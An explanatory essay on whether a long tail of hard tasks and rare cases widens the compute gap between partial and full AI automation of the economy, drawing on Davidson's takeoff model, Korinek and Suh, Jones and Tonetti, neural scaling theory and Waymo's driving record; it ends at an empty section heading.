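# Whether a Long Tail of Hard Tasks Widens the Compute Needed to Finish Automating the Economy

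## What the compute gap between partial and full automation is

The compute gap is how many times more computing power developers need to train AI that can do 100 percent of paid work than to train AI that can do 20 percent. AI already does some paid work, and many forecasters expect that it will one day be able to do all of it, but they disagree about how far apart those two points are. The compute gap is one way to measure that distance. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson estimated the gap at about 10,000 times.

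The size of the gap depends mostly on the tasks automated last: long projects, original research, skilled handwork, and tacit judgment, which experienced people exercise reliably but cannot write down as rules. These tasks may form a long tail, a small share of all work that is far harder than the rest. If so, they could need vastly more compute than the first tasks automated. The opposing argument is that AI improves at easy and hard tasks together as its general capability grows, so a system that can do a fifth of all work is already close to doing the rest.

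### Tasks and computing

A task, in this context, is a unit of work that somebody now earns money for doing, such as proofreading a document, checking a mathematical proof or giving medical advice. Tasks differ enormously in importance, so Davidson weights each one by its economic value in 2020. The full *Takeoff speeds report* gives the formula:

weight of a task = (money that all people earn while doing it) ÷ (money that all people earn)

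In an economy with two workers, a bookkeeper who earns $60,000 a year might spend half the week checking invoices, and a builder who earns $40,000 might spend a tenth. Checking invoices would then account for $34,000 of the $100,000 in total pay, so its weight would be 34 percent. "Twenty percent of tasks" therefore means tasks that account for 20 percent of pay, however many there are.

Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic. Training compute is the computation used once to make a model. Davidson took the largest training run as of mid-2022 to be about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inference compute is the computation used each time the finished model works on something. Asking a model for a hundred solutions to a mathematics problem and keeping the best one uses a hundred times the inference compute of asking once, but no extra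 training compute. The two kinds of compute can partly substitute for each other. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which keeping the best of a hundred solutions improved performance as much as using a model 30 times larger would have.

The amounts of compute are so large that forecasters count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Four orders of magnitude is a factor of 10,000. The training run for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was about 300 times bigger than GPT-2's, or roughly two and a half orders of magnitude.

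Algorithms also improve, so each operation achieves more. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying the number of operations by the efficiency of the algorithms. If the algorithms of 2025 achieve with one operation what those of 2020 achieved with ten, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 counts as 10²⁶ in 2020 terms. The compute gap is a gap in effective compute (Davidson calls it the "effective FLOP gap"), so developers can close part of it by improving algorithms, without buying more chips.

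### The step from 20 to 100 percent

Davidson asks what AI can "readily" do, meaning that organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange their work around the AI, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. A system that could handle insurance claims only after an insurer had spent three years rebuilding its records would not qualify. Performing a task is also distinct from automating it. AI can perform a task if one copy can do it, but it can automate the task only if the world has enough chips to run enough copies to replace everyone now doing it.

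Davidson admits that the starting point of 20 percent is fairly arbitrary. One or two isolated successes, such as driving, could account for all of a 5 percent starting point, while at 50 percent AI might already have transformed the economy. Twenty percent corresponds to roughly $10 trillion a year, since world output was about $100 trillion, about half of which goes to labour.

Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do 20 percent of tasks would take 10³² FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms, and AI able to do all of them 10³⁶. Everything between is interpolation. The simplest version appears in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation that the research organisation Epoch AI built partly on Davidson's ideas. Above a starting threshold, the share of tasks that AI can do rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute. With Davidson's two points put in, and C for effective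 compute, the line is:

share of tasks = 20% + 80% × (log₁₀ C − 32) ÷ 4

Each tenfold increase in compute then adds 20 percentage points, giving 40 percent of tasks at 10³³ FLOP, 60 percent at 10³⁴ and 80 percent at 10³⁵. Even on this straight line, automating the last fifth of tasks takes a run ten times the size of the one that reaches 80 percent. *GATE* acknowledges that it uses a straight line for convenience, and nobody has measured where the tasks between the two points fall. If difficulty has a long tail, the line flattens towards the top and full automation takes more compute.

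### Where the factor of 10,000 comes from

The estimate combines several lines of evidence. Davidson considers all of them weak, so the plausible range is wide, from one order of magnitude to eight. The full report gives each consideration a weight from 1 to 5.

| Consideration | Gap it suggests, in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for full automation (median guess 10³⁶ FLOP) | At most about 12 | 5 |
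| AI of 2022 was well short of 20 percent | At most about 9 | 3 |
| Some tasks give feedback only after a long time | More than 5 | 2 |
| Differences in training compute between domains | About 5; 8 is plausible | 4 |
| Gains from training compute within one domain | About 5 | 3 |
| Brain size and ability across animals | About 3; 1 is plausible | 2 |
| Brain size and IQ among humans | 2 to 3; 0.5 is plausible | 3 |
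| Practical trouble with automating half a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

The low estimates of the gap are based largely on brain size. Davidson concluded from studies of brain volume and IQ that a brain 10 percent larger might add about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase is 24 such steps, or some 110 points, roughly the difference between a person who could do less than a fifth of paid work and one who could do nearly all of it. A model ten times larger does ten times as much arithmetic on each training example and needs ten times as many examples, so the gap in training compute is about a hundredfold, or two orders of magnitude.

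This argument mistakenly puts all ability on one scale. Davidson points out that a person with an IQ of 45 cannot multiply seven-digit numbers in their head, but a calculator can multiply them. Machines have never been good at things in the same order as people, which is Davidson's main reason for expecting a wide gap. AI has large comparative advantages at some tasks, so it could automate a fifth of the economy by doing those while still being far from able to do the rest.

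The report lists what gives AI such an advantage. It helps if a system can tell within seconds, rather than months, whether it did well, if there are plenty of examples or human ratings to learn from, and if the task resembles the model's initial training (for a language model, predicting text). It also helps if the work rewards memorising a great deal or never getting tired or bored, if answers are much easier to check than to produce, or if mistakes do little harm. An AI that drafts emails, for example, can make errors at a rate that would be intolerable in one that drives. Davidson also mentions tasks for which practice in simulation carries over poorly to the real world, and tasks for which developers happen to have built specialised systems.

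Davidson estimated the gap using Lukas Finnveden's extrapolation of how successive GPT models would score on a set of language benchmarks. In that extrapolation, the last benchmark to pass 90 percent took about four or five orders of magnitude more training compute than the first. Davidson cut this to three, partly because one of the tests closely resembled the models' training and partly because newer training methods get more from each increase in compute. Davidson then added two because paid work is much more varied than language tests, for a total of five. The two added orders are a guess, and they make up two-fifths of the total. A second comparison also suggests a wide gap. AlphaStar, a system that learned the video game StarCraft II by playing, was about the same size as the early language model GPT-1 but took some 10,000 times as much compute to train.

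The difficulty of automating only part of a job, however, suggests a narrower gap. Giving a presentation involves research, planning, writing, checking and delivery. An AI that can write the slides, but only from a plan in a special format, may not save anyone time. If firms get little out of AI until it can do almost the whole job, and most jobs draw on much the same component skills, then AI that can readily do 20 percent of work will arrive only shortly before AI that can do everything. Davidson gave this consideration as much weight as the differences between domains.

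### What the measure leaves out

Several of the comparative advantages concern data, feedback or the consequences of mistakes, and have no direct connection with compute. Davidson's framework nonetheless expresses them all as extra training compute. This works if a bigger model can manage with fewer examples or vaguer feedback, but works badly if no feasible amount of compute would make up for the shortage. Davidson lists the absence of data and training environments from the model as a limitation, and suggests that a fuller version might define a joint gap in compute and data. The label "hard to automate" therefore covers four situations, of which only the first is a compute gap in the plain sense: AI may lack the compute, it may lack the data, it may have no good way to tell whether its work is good, or it may be able to do the task while costs and institutions keep a person in the job.

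The measure also covers only cognitive tasks. Davidson counts any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that "is done by the human brain". A plumber's cognitive tasks include looking at and listening to the problem, choosing a plan and deciding what to do from one second to the next, but not the physical work. AI that could do every cognitive task could therefore still leave much of plumbing, nursing and construction to people until robots could do the physical work, and the gap for the whole economy might be wider than Davidson's.

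### A gap in compute is not a gap in years

A factor of 10,000 sounds like a long wait. How long depends on how fast effective compute grows, and the basic calculation is distance divided by speed:

years = orders of magnitude to cross ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

Effective compute in the largest training run grows through better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets. Davidson estimated that human effort and investment alone would add about half an order of magnitude a year, so a gap of four orders of magnitude would take eight years to cross. Accounting more carefully for bottlenecks in human investment raised the estimate to about twelve years.

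But AI that can do a large part of the world's cognitive work can also do a large part of AI research. In Davidson's model, if AI takes over a share x of research tasks, researchers can concentrate on the rest, and output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). If AI does its own tasks in great abundance, output rises further, up to a ceiling of about 1/(1 − x)³. The ceiling exists because the remaining human tasks limit total output, however much AI does. Research speeds up by a factor of between 1.25 and 2 at 20 percent automation, between 2 and 8 at 50 percent, and between 4 and 64 at 75 percent. With this feedback in the simulation, the best-guess time to cross the gap fell from about twelve years to about five. The median over 10,000 simulations with varying inputs was three years, partly because the typical gap in those runs was 3.3 orders of magnitude and partly because Davidson allowed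 for AI research being easier to automate than the economy at large.

Economic growth can have a similar effect by increasing spending on AI development. Epoch AI found that in *GATE*, under default settings, growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI does only 30 percent of tasks, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI development. These models largely leave out delays. Davidson's framework has no lag between developing AI and using it. After allowing for such frictions, Davidson's own distribution was very broad, with a median of three years and a one-in-ten chance of more than twenty.

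If the compute needed for full automation stays fixed, a wider gap brings full automation sooner, because AI reaches the 20 percent mark with less compute and so starts helping with research earlier. The long-tail argument is usually about a different case, in which the first fifth of tasks is no easier than expected and the last ones are harder. Full automation then requires more compute, and some of that increase delays it.

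Davidson's estimate of 10,000 dates from 2023 and drew on impressions of even older systems. It also depended on how much compute full automation would take. If full automation took only 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, Davidson would have guessed a gap of two to three orders of magnitude, and if it took 10³⁸ or more, five to six. Davidson does not appear to have published a new figure for the step from 20 to 100 percent. *GATE* uses the same concept, and its default settings imply a gap of about six orders of magnitude. But it counts from the small share of tasks that AI does at the outset, so the larger number does not reflect a view that the last tasks are harder than Davidson thought. Other recent forecasts have different targets. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (elifland, bhalstead and colleagues, 2025) forecasts dates for milestones that include the full automation of coding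 and the arrival of superintelligence. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) deals with AI research, which is a small part of the economy and, if Davidson is right, one of the easier parts to automate.

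## How the spread of task difficulty sets the width of the gap

On the straight line from 20 to 100 percent, the last few tasks cost little more compute than the ones just before them. People who expect a long tail think that the last few tasks account for most of the compute. Their argument has four premises:

1. Tasks differ in how much compute AI needs to do them.
2. The differences are heavy-tailed: a few tasks need so much more than the rest that they dominate the total.
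3. Full automation requires AI to do those few tasks as well.
4. Compute is what AI lacks for them, rather than data, feedback or permission.

Davidson's estimate already includes differences in task difficulty, since it puts the compute needed for the hardest task at 10,000 times that for tasks at the 20 percent mark. Each of the other premises can be wrong independently. If the hardest tasks don't need so much more compute than the rest, the gap is narrow. If the economy can manage without automating them, the gap may be wide but doesn't have to be fully closed. And if AI lacks data or legal permission, the compute gap may be small while full automation remains far off.

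A distribution can be lopsided without having a heavy tail. On the straight line, half of the tasks above the 20 percent mark need less than 10³⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of what the hardest task needs, but no task needs more than 10³⁶ FLOP. A heavy tail may have no such maximum.

### Korinek and Suh's model

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) work out how different distributions of task difficulty would affect output and wages in an economy approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task people can. They divide work into "atomistic" tasks, which are much smaller than the entries in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, involves recalling a theory, preparing slides, producing speech and reading the students' faces.

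Each small task has a complexity, which Korinek and Suh prefer to measure as the number of operations a machine needs to do it. This ranks tasks differently than human effort would. An addition takes a computer one operation but probably takes the brain the equivalent of billions, while walking over uneven ground feels effortless to people but takes a machine a great deal of computation.

At any moment, machines can do every task below some threshold of complexity, and only people can do the tasks above it. The threshold rises exponentially at a rate g that Korinek and Suh take as given, much as chip performance doubles about every two years under Moore's law. How much automation this brings depends on how many tasks the threshold passes as it rises. Korinek and Suh consider two shapes for the distribution of tasks by complexity.

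In the unbounded case, complexity follows a Pareto distribution, whose tail thins out slowly and never ends:

share of tasks more complex than i = i^(−λ)

A smaller λ means a thicker tail. As the threshold rises at rate g, the share of tasks left to people shrinks at rate λg. It falls by the same proportion every year and never reaches zero.

In the bounded case, Korinek and Suh give task complexity a maximum and spread the tasks evenly over the logarithm of complexity. The automated share then rises linearly with the logarithm of the threshold and reaches 100 percent on a definite date. *GATE* has the same shape, so it has no long tail.

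Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Distribution of tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Pareto; people lose 1 percent of their remaining tasks each year | Output grows about 2 percent a year, wages keep rising, and full automation never arrives |
| Baseline AGI | Bounded; full automation after 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before full automation; growth settles at 18 percent a year |
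| Aggressive AGI | Bounded; full automation after 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A mixture of bounded and Pareto | Wages collapse early, then start to recover around year 9 |

The 5 and 20 years are inputs that Korinek and Suh took from a guess the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023. Wages collapse when so few tasks remain for people that some workers have to compete directly with machines, which lowers everyone's pay to what a machine earns.

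Korinek and Suh's "bout of automation" scenario comes closest to the long-tail argument. AI takes over a large part of all work within a few years, and people keep the rest. Wages recover once the economy has built enough machines to make labour scarce again. But Korinek and Suh suggest that the remaining tasks might exist "because of legal or cultural reasons". Priests and judges, for instance, might keep their jobs because society wants people in them. The equations are the same whether AI cannot do a task or society reserves it for people, so the scenario does not show that the remaining tasks need more compute.

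An endless tail does not protect wages by itself. With Korinek and Suh's settings, wages collapse if people lose more than about 18 percent of their remaining tasks each year. That rate is the product of λ and g, so a thicker tail lowers it in the same way as slower progress in computing. In the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version, Korinek and Suh accordingly state the condition for lasting human work as slow enough automation.

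### How much compute a heavy tail adds

The Pareto formula also gives the width of a compute gap. Suppose that the share of tasks AI cannot yet do falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −k, where k plays the part of λ. AI that can do 20 percent of tasks leaves 80 percent, and AI that can do 99 percent leaves 1 percent, so the remainder has to shrink by a factor of 80:

increase in compute = 80^(1/k)

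The gap is 80-fold with k = 1, 6,400-fold with k = 0.5, and about 41 million-fold with k = 0.25, so it is very sensitive to the thickness of the tail. Davidson's factor of 10,000 corresponds to a k of about 0.48, if "full" automation means 99 percent. At that value, each further tenfold cut in the remaining tasks requires about 126 times as much compute.

| Share of tasks left when automation counts as full | Compute needed, relative to the 20 percent mark (k ≈ 0.48) |
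|---|---|
| 10 percent | 80 times |
| 5 percent | 340 times |
| 1 percent | 10,000 times |
| 0.1 percent | 1.3 million times |
| 0.01 percent | 160 million times |
| None | No finite amount is enough |

With a tail like this, the width of the gap depends mainly on what percentage of tasks counts as full automation. Davidson writes "~100%" and "~all" cognitive tasks. On the straight line, this approximation matters little, because going from 99 to 100 percent takes only 12 percent more compute. But on the Pareto curve, "~100%" could correspond to any number in the lower half of the table.

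The choice of endpoint also affects the estimate of k. If the factor of 10,000 instead takes AI to where only 0.1 percent of tasks remain, k is about 0.73, and AI reaches 99 percent with just 420 times the compute it needed for 20 percent. We can therefore learn little about the tail from a single number for the gap.

The two curves differ in the middle of the range. Going from 20 to 80 percent of tasks automated takes a thousandfold increase in compute on the straight line, but only about an 18-fold increase on the Pareto curve with k = 0.48. If the total increase in compute is the same, a heavy tail means that progress is fast through most tasks and slow through the last ones. Rapid progress through the middle of the range would therefore not be evidence against a long tail.

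Estimating k from the pace of past automation gives absurd answers. In the business-as-usual scenario, people lose 1 percent of their remaining tasks a year, so it takes about 440 years to go from 80 percent left to 1 percent left. Korinek (2024) calculated in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that the effective compute used to train the leading AI systems was growing tenfold a year. If that growth continued for all 440 years, the gap would be 440 orders of magnitude. Even if compute only doubled every two years, the gap would be 66 orders of magnitude.

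Past automation was slow mostly for reasons unrelated to compute. Combine harvesters, for example, displaced farm workers without requiring any AI training. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post by a critic of the economist Charles Jones, notes that a steady decay in the share of unautomated tasks implies a long tail. The critic nonetheless expects automation sooner than Jones does, and attributes the disagreement to different beliefs about how many kinds of work a single AI system will be able to do. If one system can do many, the history of single-purpose machines is a poor guide to the pace of AI automation.

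If training compute did set the threshold in Korinek and Suh's model, a tail with k = 0.48 would hardly slow automation. If that compute grew tenfold a year, AI would take over about two-thirds of the remaining tasks every year, far above the 18 percent at which wages collapse. A gap of Davidson's size is hard to reconcile with steadily rising wages, even if the tail never ends.

### Why the last tasks matter

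Whether the economy could ignore one percent of tasks depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Korinek and Suh assume that σ is below one, which makes tasks complements. Extra output of one task then cannot fully replace another, just as more diagnoses at a hospital cannot replace setting broken bones.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links. They ask how much total output could rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of all spending, the answer is:

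output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, so if σ is 0.5, infinite productivity in software would raise output by only 2 percent. Cognitive labour accounts for perhaps a third, and making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by 18 percent if σ is 0.3, by 50 percent if σ is 0.5, and by 238 percent if σ is 0.75. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, because most estimates of how easily machines substitute for workers are low, and even these should overstate σ.

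At σ = 0.3, the formula implies that output at most doubles when machines become infinitely productive at 80 percent of the economy. The limit is 3.6-fold at 95 percent and about 7-fold at 99 percent, and it disappears only at 100 percent. For this reason, Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

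These ceilings are low partly because the calculation assumes workers stay in their current tasks. If they move from automated tasks to the remaining ones, the exponent becomes 1/(1−σ). In an economy where workers started evenly spread over equally important tasks, the ceiling would then be about 72-fold at 95 percent automation and about 720-fold at 99 percent. Davidson's limit on the speed-up of research, 1/(1 − x)³, uses the same formula with σ at two-thirds. The last tasks always set a limit, but a world that had automated 99 percent of work might become hundreds of times richer before reaching it. The case that the tail matters is much stronger if retraining is hard.

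Complementarity raises the value of the remaining tasks without changing how much compute they need. Davidson's weights stay fixed at 2020 pay, but as machines make everything else abundant, spending shifts towards whatever people still have to do. Work that was 1 percent of pay in 2020 could eventually account for most income. High pay is in turn a strong reason to automate the work. In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Nottingham abandons for this reason the hope that people could keep their share of income by taking on ever more complex tasks. If more compute were enough to automate the remaining tasks, their value would attract the money to buy it.

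### Compute to train a model and compute to run it

Korinek and Suh measure a task's complexity by the inference compute needed to perform it, whereas Davidson measures the gap in training compute. A task can take little compute to perform but a lot to learn, so a heavy tail in one measure need not mean a heavy tail in the other.

*GATE* assigns every task a training compute threshold and a minimum amount of runtime compute, both of which rise exponentially from the simplest task to the most complex. A model below a task's training threshold can still do the task by using more runtime compute, up to a limit. Epoch AI assumed that the two requirements rise together.

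The tail affects training compute and runtime compute differently. A single model that can do everything needs a training run large enough for the hardest task, however rare that task is, while runtime compute adds up over all the work. In the Pareto example, a tenfold cut in the remaining tasks requires a training run 126 times larger. If runtime compute had the same tail, each newly automated task would need up to 126 times more of it, but there would be only a tenth as many of these tasks, so the total would rise about 13-fold. The total would still grow without limit as the remaining tasks were automated, because a Pareto distribution with k below one has no finite average.

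With the default settings in Davidson's model, training an AGI takes about 13 orders of magnitude more compute than running it for a normal working year, according to a comment under the forum post *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. Davidson therefore found that the compute needed to run AI rarely limits automation. Korinek and Suh's distributions show how a tail of hard tasks would affect the economy, but they are not estimates of Davidson's gap.

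### Whether the tail has an end

The main argument for a bounded tail is that people already do all these tasks, using brains that perform a finite amount of computation. If a surgeon completes an operation in four hours, the thinking took at most four hours of one brain's computation. A machine with algorithms as efficient as the brain's would need no more than that. Korinek and Suh use this reasoning to justify their two AGI scenarios.

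Davidson's gap concerns only tasks that people did for pay in 2020, so new kinds of work could keep people employed but could not lengthen the tail of hard tasks. Nottingham was initially attracted to the idea that work keeps growing more complex, noting that many people now do narrow versions of what would once have been the work of a "scribe" or "philosopher". But Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs recombine old atomistic tasks. Prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI models, consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before such models existed.

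Even if task difficulty has an upper bound, people can still have work for most of a century before automation is complete. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) illustrates this with one cognitive task and one physical task. In the example, the world's AI computing capacity grows by about 22 percent a year, and the physical task needs 10²¹ FLOP a year to replace each hour of human work, ten million times more than the cognitive task. Because of that difference, machines fully take over the cognitive task after about 11.5 years but the physical task only after about 92. These numbers are illustrative.

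The brain argument is much weaker for training. A training run's compute is roughly the compute per example multiplied by the number of examples, and the size of the brain limits only the compute per example. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* makes this distinction. Evidence from neuroscience suggests how large a model must be to match the brain on anything a person can do within a second. But the compute needed to train a model of that size is lowest when feedback is frequent and rich, as in predicting text, and highest when feedback is rare and poor, as in learning by trial and error over very long episodes.

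Two tasks could therefore need models of the same size but very different amounts of training compute. In Davidson's illustration, a model that has to think for a month before it learns whether it did well needs about five orders of magnitude more compute per example than one that has to think for ten seconds. This difference alone is larger than Davidson's whole gap, and it can arise even if no task exceeds the brain's capacity.

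Human learning also suggests some limit on training. A surgeon learns the job within a few decades, so the skill can be learned with a finite amount of experience and computation. But an infant's brain starts with a structure that evolution shaped over a very long time, and today's training methods may use experience far less efficiently than people do, so the tail could still be very long. Davidson assumes at the outset that some finite amount of compute would have been enough with the algorithms of 2020, rather than deriving a limit from the brain.

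A shortage of examples can also leave a long tail by itself. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which data, not compute, drives automation. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another and one technical condition holds, the economy approaches full automation regardless of how much data it starts with or how unevenly data helps with different tasks, but it gets there only in the limit. An economy with no compute gap could therefore also have a shrinking remainder of unautomated tasks that never quite disappears.

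The early stages of automation may not reveal which kind of tail there is. Jones and Tonetti simulated three futures: machines eventually take over every task, people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. When machines in the simulation improved at a pace matching the US private sector since 1950, the three growth paths were indistinguishable for the next 75 years. When all machines improved as fast as those in the computer industry, the paths separated before 2060, with explosive growth where people had no tasks left and a slowdown where they kept 3 percent.

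## Rare cases within a task and hard tasks across the economy

In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, people keep some tasks forever because machines never learn to do them at all. These are hard tasks, as open-heart surgery is for today's AI. But people who discuss AI's long tail often mean rare cases, which are unusual situations within a task that a machine already does well most of the time, such as a parade across the route of a driverless taxi. Hard tasks and rare cases may both take a great deal of compute to master, but their economic effects differ because a taxi company can turn down the ride, while a hospital cannot do without the surgery.

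### What one more nine costs

Some situations within a task come up far more often than others. In many kinds of data, an item's frequency falls roughly as a power of its rank, a pattern called Zipf's law and best known from word counts. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports the same pattern in the board positions a game-playing AI encounters in Connect Four and Pentago. Driving is at least as uneven. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) sorted about 8,000 hours of driving by manoeuvre and found that 91.8 percent was lane keeping, 5.2 percent turns and 3 percent lane changes. A lane change to avoid a fallen mattress would be a tiny part of that 3 percent.

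A theory of how neural networks learn explains why such rare cases could take a lot of compute to learn. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network's abilities come in units called quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Networks learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and a larger model or a longer training run adds quanta that are needed less often.

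Suppose that the share of cases calling for the k-th quantum is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), which is Zipf's law with an adjustable exponent. The cases that a network with n quanta cannot handle are then all those that call for a quantum further down the list, and their share shrinks as a power of n:

share of cases not covered ∝ n^(−α)

This has the same form as the Pareto tail across tasks, with skills in place of compute, and a smaller α again means a thicker tail. To convert skills into resources, Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and that a network needs a minimum number of examples to learn each one. Since the n-th quantum is useful in only about one case in n^(α+1), the training data needed to learn the first n quanta grows in proportion to n^(α+1).

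Engineers count reliability in nines, so 99 percent is two nines and 99.9 percent is three. One more nine means a tenfold cut in failures. Training compute is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the number of examples, so the model implies:

increase in compute for one more nine = 10^(1/α) × 10^((α+1)/α) = 10^((α+2)/α)

| Increase needed for one more nine | α = 0.4 | α = 0.083 |
|---|---|---|
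| Parameters | About 320 times | About 10¹² times |
| Training examples | About 3,200 times | About 10¹³ times |
| Training compute | 1 million times | About 10²⁵ times |

The α value of 0.4 comes from an artificial test. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 versions of a puzzle, some much more common than others. Each version asked whether three particular bits in a string add up to an odd or an even number. The networks learned individual versions abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while their average error fell smoothly. If the number of possible situations were unlimited, a system with this α would need about 180 skills to cover 90 percent of cases, 58,000 to cover 99 percent and 18 million to cover 99.9 percent.

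Michaud and colleagues obtained an α of 0.083 by measuring how the average error in predicting the next piece of text fell as language models grew. That average is not a failure rate at any job, so it doesn't show that a more reliable assistant would take 10²⁵ times as much compute. The figure mainly illustrates how sensitive the required compute is to α. Michaud and colleagues also grouped one small model's predictions by the skill they seemed to draw on, and the sizes of the groups suggested an α of about 0.24. At that value, one more nine takes about two billion times the compute. They put the uncertainty in this estimate at 0.2 or more, a range wide enough to include almost any compute figure in the table.

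Other assumptions give lower compute estimates. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes an alternative "Domino" model, in which the number of training steps grows only in proportion to the number of skills, and argues that it fits published results better. With α at 0.4, one more nine would take 100,000 times the compute instead of a million. Michaud and colleagues also acknowledge that larger networks learn more from each example, which their model ignores, and that skills may build on one another. A driver who understands what traffic cones are for can handle an arrangement of cones that no one has seen before. The more a system can reuse its skills this way, the less reliably the number of separate situations predicts the compute needed to handle them.

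Extra compute may also not produce the missing skills. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the model to the case where developers run out of new data and repeatedly train on what they have. More passes over the same examples do not add new rare skills, so the amount of unique data limits how far down the list a language model can get, however large it is.

### Driverless cars

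Driving is the best publicly documented example of a machine learning to handle rare cases. Google started the project that became Waymo, now Alphabet's robotaxi company, in 2009. In 2015 one of its cars gave a convincing demonstration by carrying a passenger through Austin with nobody else aboard, but the public could not book rides without a safety driver until five years later, in 2020, around Phoenix. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million driverless miles. Three years later its cars were covering more than four million miles a week.

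Waymo has since analysed 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They had 95 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. Waymo's cars are therefore about 0.75 of a nine better than human drivers on injury crashes and 1.3 nines better on serious ones.

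This is the company's own analysis, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large improvement. It compared about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places and found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was higher than the human rate only in Austin.

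A crash rate is an average over all driving, so it can be excellent while the car still handles rare cases badly. About half of the injury crashes in Waymo's data were ordinary front-to-rear collisions, and the count includes crashes that were the other driver's fault. The human figures also leave out freeways, where Waymo's most visible trouble with rare cases has occurred.

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active road closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) responded by barring Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", and that Waymo then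 stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. The company said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions.

In 2024 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, was already asking Waymo about cars that had driven into construction zones. In the spring of 2026 Waymo suspended freeway rides and recalled about 4,000 vehicles after 13 incidents at closed freeway work zones, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. It later resumed the rides, and within months its cars were driving into closures again.

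### Compute, data, sensors or maps

If driving became reliable mainly because developers used more compute, that would support the idea that rare cases widen the compute gap. Compute clearly helped. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a series of Waymo models to predict how nearby road users would move and to plan the car's path. Prediction error fell as a power of training compute, and larger models also drove better in simulations where their actions affected what happened next.

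But the same experiments suggest that driving needs an unusual amount of data. For a given training budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which left much more of the budget for examples. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because less common kinds of driving take more data to learn.

The data came from 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by human safety drivers. A situation that arises once in a million miles would appear only five or six times in that much ordinary driving. If a model needed a hundred examples, more training on the same miles would not supply them, but a fleet that covers four million miles a week would meet the situation a hundred times in about six months. Much of the progress on rare cases may therefore have had to wait until cars were on the road.

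Some of the necessary information isn't in driving logs, so no amount of training on ordinary traffic would reveal it. For example, Waymo (2023) learned from emergency crews that they find it more reassuring when a car that has to turn around at a blocked road reverses first.

Limiting where the cars drive has also removed many rare cases. Waymo's cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads, analysts told Quartz (2026). The cities in Waymo's crash analysis have no appreciable snow, whereas 5 percent of the driving that Naumann and colleagues studied took place on snow or ice. Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) reports that only five of Waymo's 13 operating areas had freeway rides before the November pause. Some of the excluded cases return as the service expands. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026)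 describes cars that keep meeting situations they have no script for.

The contribution of sensors is harder to judge. Laser scanners and radar can reveal an obstacle that a camera misses in the dark, which turns a difficult case into an easy one without extra training. But Waymo improved its sensors, models, data and maps over the same years, so its record does not isolate the effect of any one.

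Data and restricted territory probably explain more of Waymo's success than compute does. Construction zones complicate this explanation, though. The data that Baniodeh and colleagues used already included them, along with road closures and freeways, so Waymo did not simply lack examples. Closures may vary so much that each one is partly new. If so, a model with a better general understanding of roads might help more than further examples would, and developing one could well take more compute.

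### What happens to the cases a machine cannot handle

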